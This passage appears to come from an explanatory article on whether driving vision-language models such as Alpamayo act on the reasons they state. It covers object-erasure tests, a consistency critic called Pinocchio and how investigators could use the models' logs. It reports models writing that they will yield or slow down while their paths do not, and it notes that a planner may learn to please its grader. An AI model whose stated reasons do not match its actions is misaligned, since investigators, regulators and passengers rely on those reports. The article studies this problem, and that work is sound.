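So Alpamayo 1.5 may not have contradicted itself in all of the other 84 scenes. A fairer test would measure the car's position relative to the lane and follow it over time. The results do show that a reader can't tell from "left" or "right" in Alpamayo's reasons which side of its present heading the car will be on six seconds later. The median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

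The direction of a turn is also only part of a manoeuvre. For the woman at the crossing, what matters is whether the car slows down or stops. The researchers had a language model label the stated changes of speed too, but they give agreement rates only for direction. The test therefore doesn't show how often these models slow down when they write that they are slowing down.

### Taking the object out of the picture

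In the third part of the study, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead of the words. They found scenes in which a model's reason named a single object, such as a stopped truck, and used image-editing software to erase that object from every frame. They chose software that could also remove shadows and reflections, because a truck's shadow on the road would still reveal its presence. After discarding poor edits, they had 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and produced a new path.

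None of the new reasons described the missing object as still present. This suggests that the models named these objects because something in the images indicated them, and not because trucks and pedestrians are common in driving explanations. But it shows only that the images influence the stated reasons. A passenger commenting on the drive would also stop mentioning the truck, even though the passenger's comments don't control the car.

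The paths didn't always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same. If the truck had been the reason for the original path, removing it should have changed the path. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand and didn't report how often such failures occurred.

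Erasing a pedestrian from the scene might remove both "yield" from the model's stated reason and the braking from its planned path. This would not show that the reason controls the braking, since the erasure could affect each separately. Combining this test with edits to the text would be more informative. A researcher could erase the pedestrian but keep the original reason, or keep the pedestrian and insert the reason the model wrote without her. If the model braked only when the pedestrian was present, whichever reason it was given, the text would not be controlling the braking.

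### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

In a July 2026 study, Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects what produced the action, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful. Alpamayo's reasoning appears to be functional. In 75 difficult closed-loop simulations, the version that wrote causes for its actions left the road in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for a version that produced only paths. This improvement doesn't show that any particular stated reason produced the action. For example, learning to write about pedestrians may teach a model to notice them, even if the sentence it writes at a crossing plays no part in its braking.

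To see whether better driving and better reasons go together, the researchers used 200 recorded scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the image. The researchers also checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The path improved most reliably in scenes where the reason had improved, but it also improved in scenes where neither reason fitted the image and in scenes where the earlier reason was better.

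Foutter and colleagues call the connection weak and inconclusive, which is fair given that one annotator reviewed only 200 scenes, divided into small groups. The review also can't show what produced any single trajectory. Still, it is a reason not to treat better trajectories as evidence of better explanations.

### A critic that checks each step

Their remedy was to reward a planner for reasons that hold together from the scene to the path. The planner writes a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, then outputs a path $a$. With $o$ for the camera image, the reasoning passes if

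$$R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a) = 1$$

Each $R$ is 1 if the two items in brackets fit together and 0 if they don't, so one mismatch fails the whole test. At the crossing, the description must match the image, a waiting pedestrian must justify slowing, "yield" must follow from that justification, and the car must slow down along the path. The last check compares the path directly with the justification, in case the manoeuvre's label is so vague that it could fit both even when they don't fit each other.

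People can't check every attempt during training, so the researchers built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 40,000 examples that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled as consistent or inconsistent, including ordinary planner output and examples with deliberate errors. On 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check.

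The planner's reward combined the accuracy of its path with the sum of the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities, so one low probability sharply reduced the reward even if the other four were high. If the critic gives each check a 90 per cent chance of being consistent, the sum is −0.53. If one of them falls to 10 per cent, the sum drops to −2.72.

The planner learned from American drives, and the researchers tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

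| Training after imitation | Passed all five checks | Average error of the path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Judge comparing reasons with an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio and for accurate paths | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper's summary reports gains in faithfulness of 4 and 18 per cent. These are percentage-point gains in consistency, the differences between 61.4 and the two figures given above it. The improvement over training on paths alone is large, but path accuracy fell by about 4 per cent. Nearly two-fifths of the planner's outputs still failed at least one check.

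Most of the advantage over the expert comparison came from the two checks that involve the path. The expert comparison did better at matching the description to the image, where Pinocchio was less accurate. Gemini both labelled the critic's training examples and graded the final results, so the planner may have learned partly to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent, even when that rating is wrong.

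The team also tested rare dangers by having Gemini add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. Gemini then judged whether the planner's words and path both responded to the hazard and agreed with each other. The planner trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 per cent. The reported 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness is therefore a difference of about five scenes to three, which could easily be chance.

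In one example with an artificially added cyclist, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The planner trained with Pinocchio wrote that it would brake and did so.

When scored separately, the Pinocchio planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes and its reasoning in 18.2 per cent. So in most of the scenes where the path reacted appropriately, its stated reasoning did not match.

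### Why a consistent reason may still not be the cause

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass their checks, provided the checks are perfect. They call a model faithful only if each stage depends solely on the stage before it. The manoeuvre then comes from the justification and the path from the manoeuvre, so each must fit the one before. If a model fails a perfect check, its reasoning therefore isn't faithful in this sense.

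A model can pass all five checks even if its stated reason didn't cause its action. Suppose a model has learned to slow down when the car ahead brakes and, separately, to mention pedestrians near crossings. The car ahead brakes for a woman at the kerb. The model writes that a pedestrian is waiting, that it should yield and that it will slow down, and then it slows down. It passes every check, although it would have slowed for the brake lights even if no pedestrian had been there. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that a model can compute its path without using the text.

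Varying the scenes can expose such a model. If the woman waits and there is no car ahead, it will write the same words but keep its speed, so the check on the path will fail. Consistency over many scenes that separate the possible causes is better evidence than consistency in scenes where those causes occur together, though it still can't rule out a shared cause that nobody thought to vary.

One of the comparison planners in the study came closer to being trained so that its reasons would influence its driving, because its reward depended on what happened when the researchers substituted other reasons. It passed all five checks in 43.9 per cent of scenes, hardly more than the planner trained only for accurate paths. Its reasons could still have had more influence on its driving, because the checks measure how well the words fit the path, not whether the words affect it.

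The strict definition is also undesirable for a car, because if the path depended only on the word "yield", the planner would have no information about where the crossing was. A more sensible requirement is that the stated reason determines which manoeuvre the car makes, and the images determine the exact path. Editing the reason should then change whether the car yields without affecting whether it stays on the road. Neither study reports results that separate these two effects.

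### What an investigator could infer

Suppose a car with such a model hits the woman at the crossing. Its log contains the sentence "slowing for a pedestrian near the crosswalk", but its speed record shows no braking. The planned path would help an investigator find where this mismatch arose. If the path included slowing down, the fault lies in a later part of the system. If it didn't, the model's stated action didn't match the path it planned.

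The sentence is also evidence, though not proof, that the model had received information about a pedestrian. The models in the erasure test stopped naming objects that had been removed, but *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained by imitation may invent causes that aren't in the scene.

If the log records only a clear road, the investigator can't conclude that the model missed the pedestrian, because the painted hazards often affected the path without appearing in the model's stated reasons. If the car did brake, a sentence about the pedestrian wouldn't establish that it braked because of her, or that it would brake for the next person.

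To learn more, the investigator would have to run the model again. With the same software, images, motion history and random seed, it should reproduce the original path. The investigator could then erase the pedestrian or the brake lights ahead from the images and see which change keeps the model from braking. This works only if the car stored those inputs. The position, speed and weather data that the German bill requires would not be enough alone.

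A regulator could similarly use stated reasons to find failures to investigate. If a model often writes "yield" but keeps its speed, that is a defect whether the statement or the driving is wrong, and a manufacturer could report how often it happens in each software version. A low rate would not show that the model yields because it gives weight to pedestrians. To test that, the regulator would need closed-loop tests that add and remove pedestrians, keep the rest of the traffic the same, and measure how the car drives.

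Those tests would have to use the model that runs in the car. Manalu and colleagues examined Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor, not the newer Alpamayo 2 Super or the smaller models meant to run on board. A small model trained to copy a larger one could accurately reproduce its stated reasons without reproducing whatever influence they had on the car's path.
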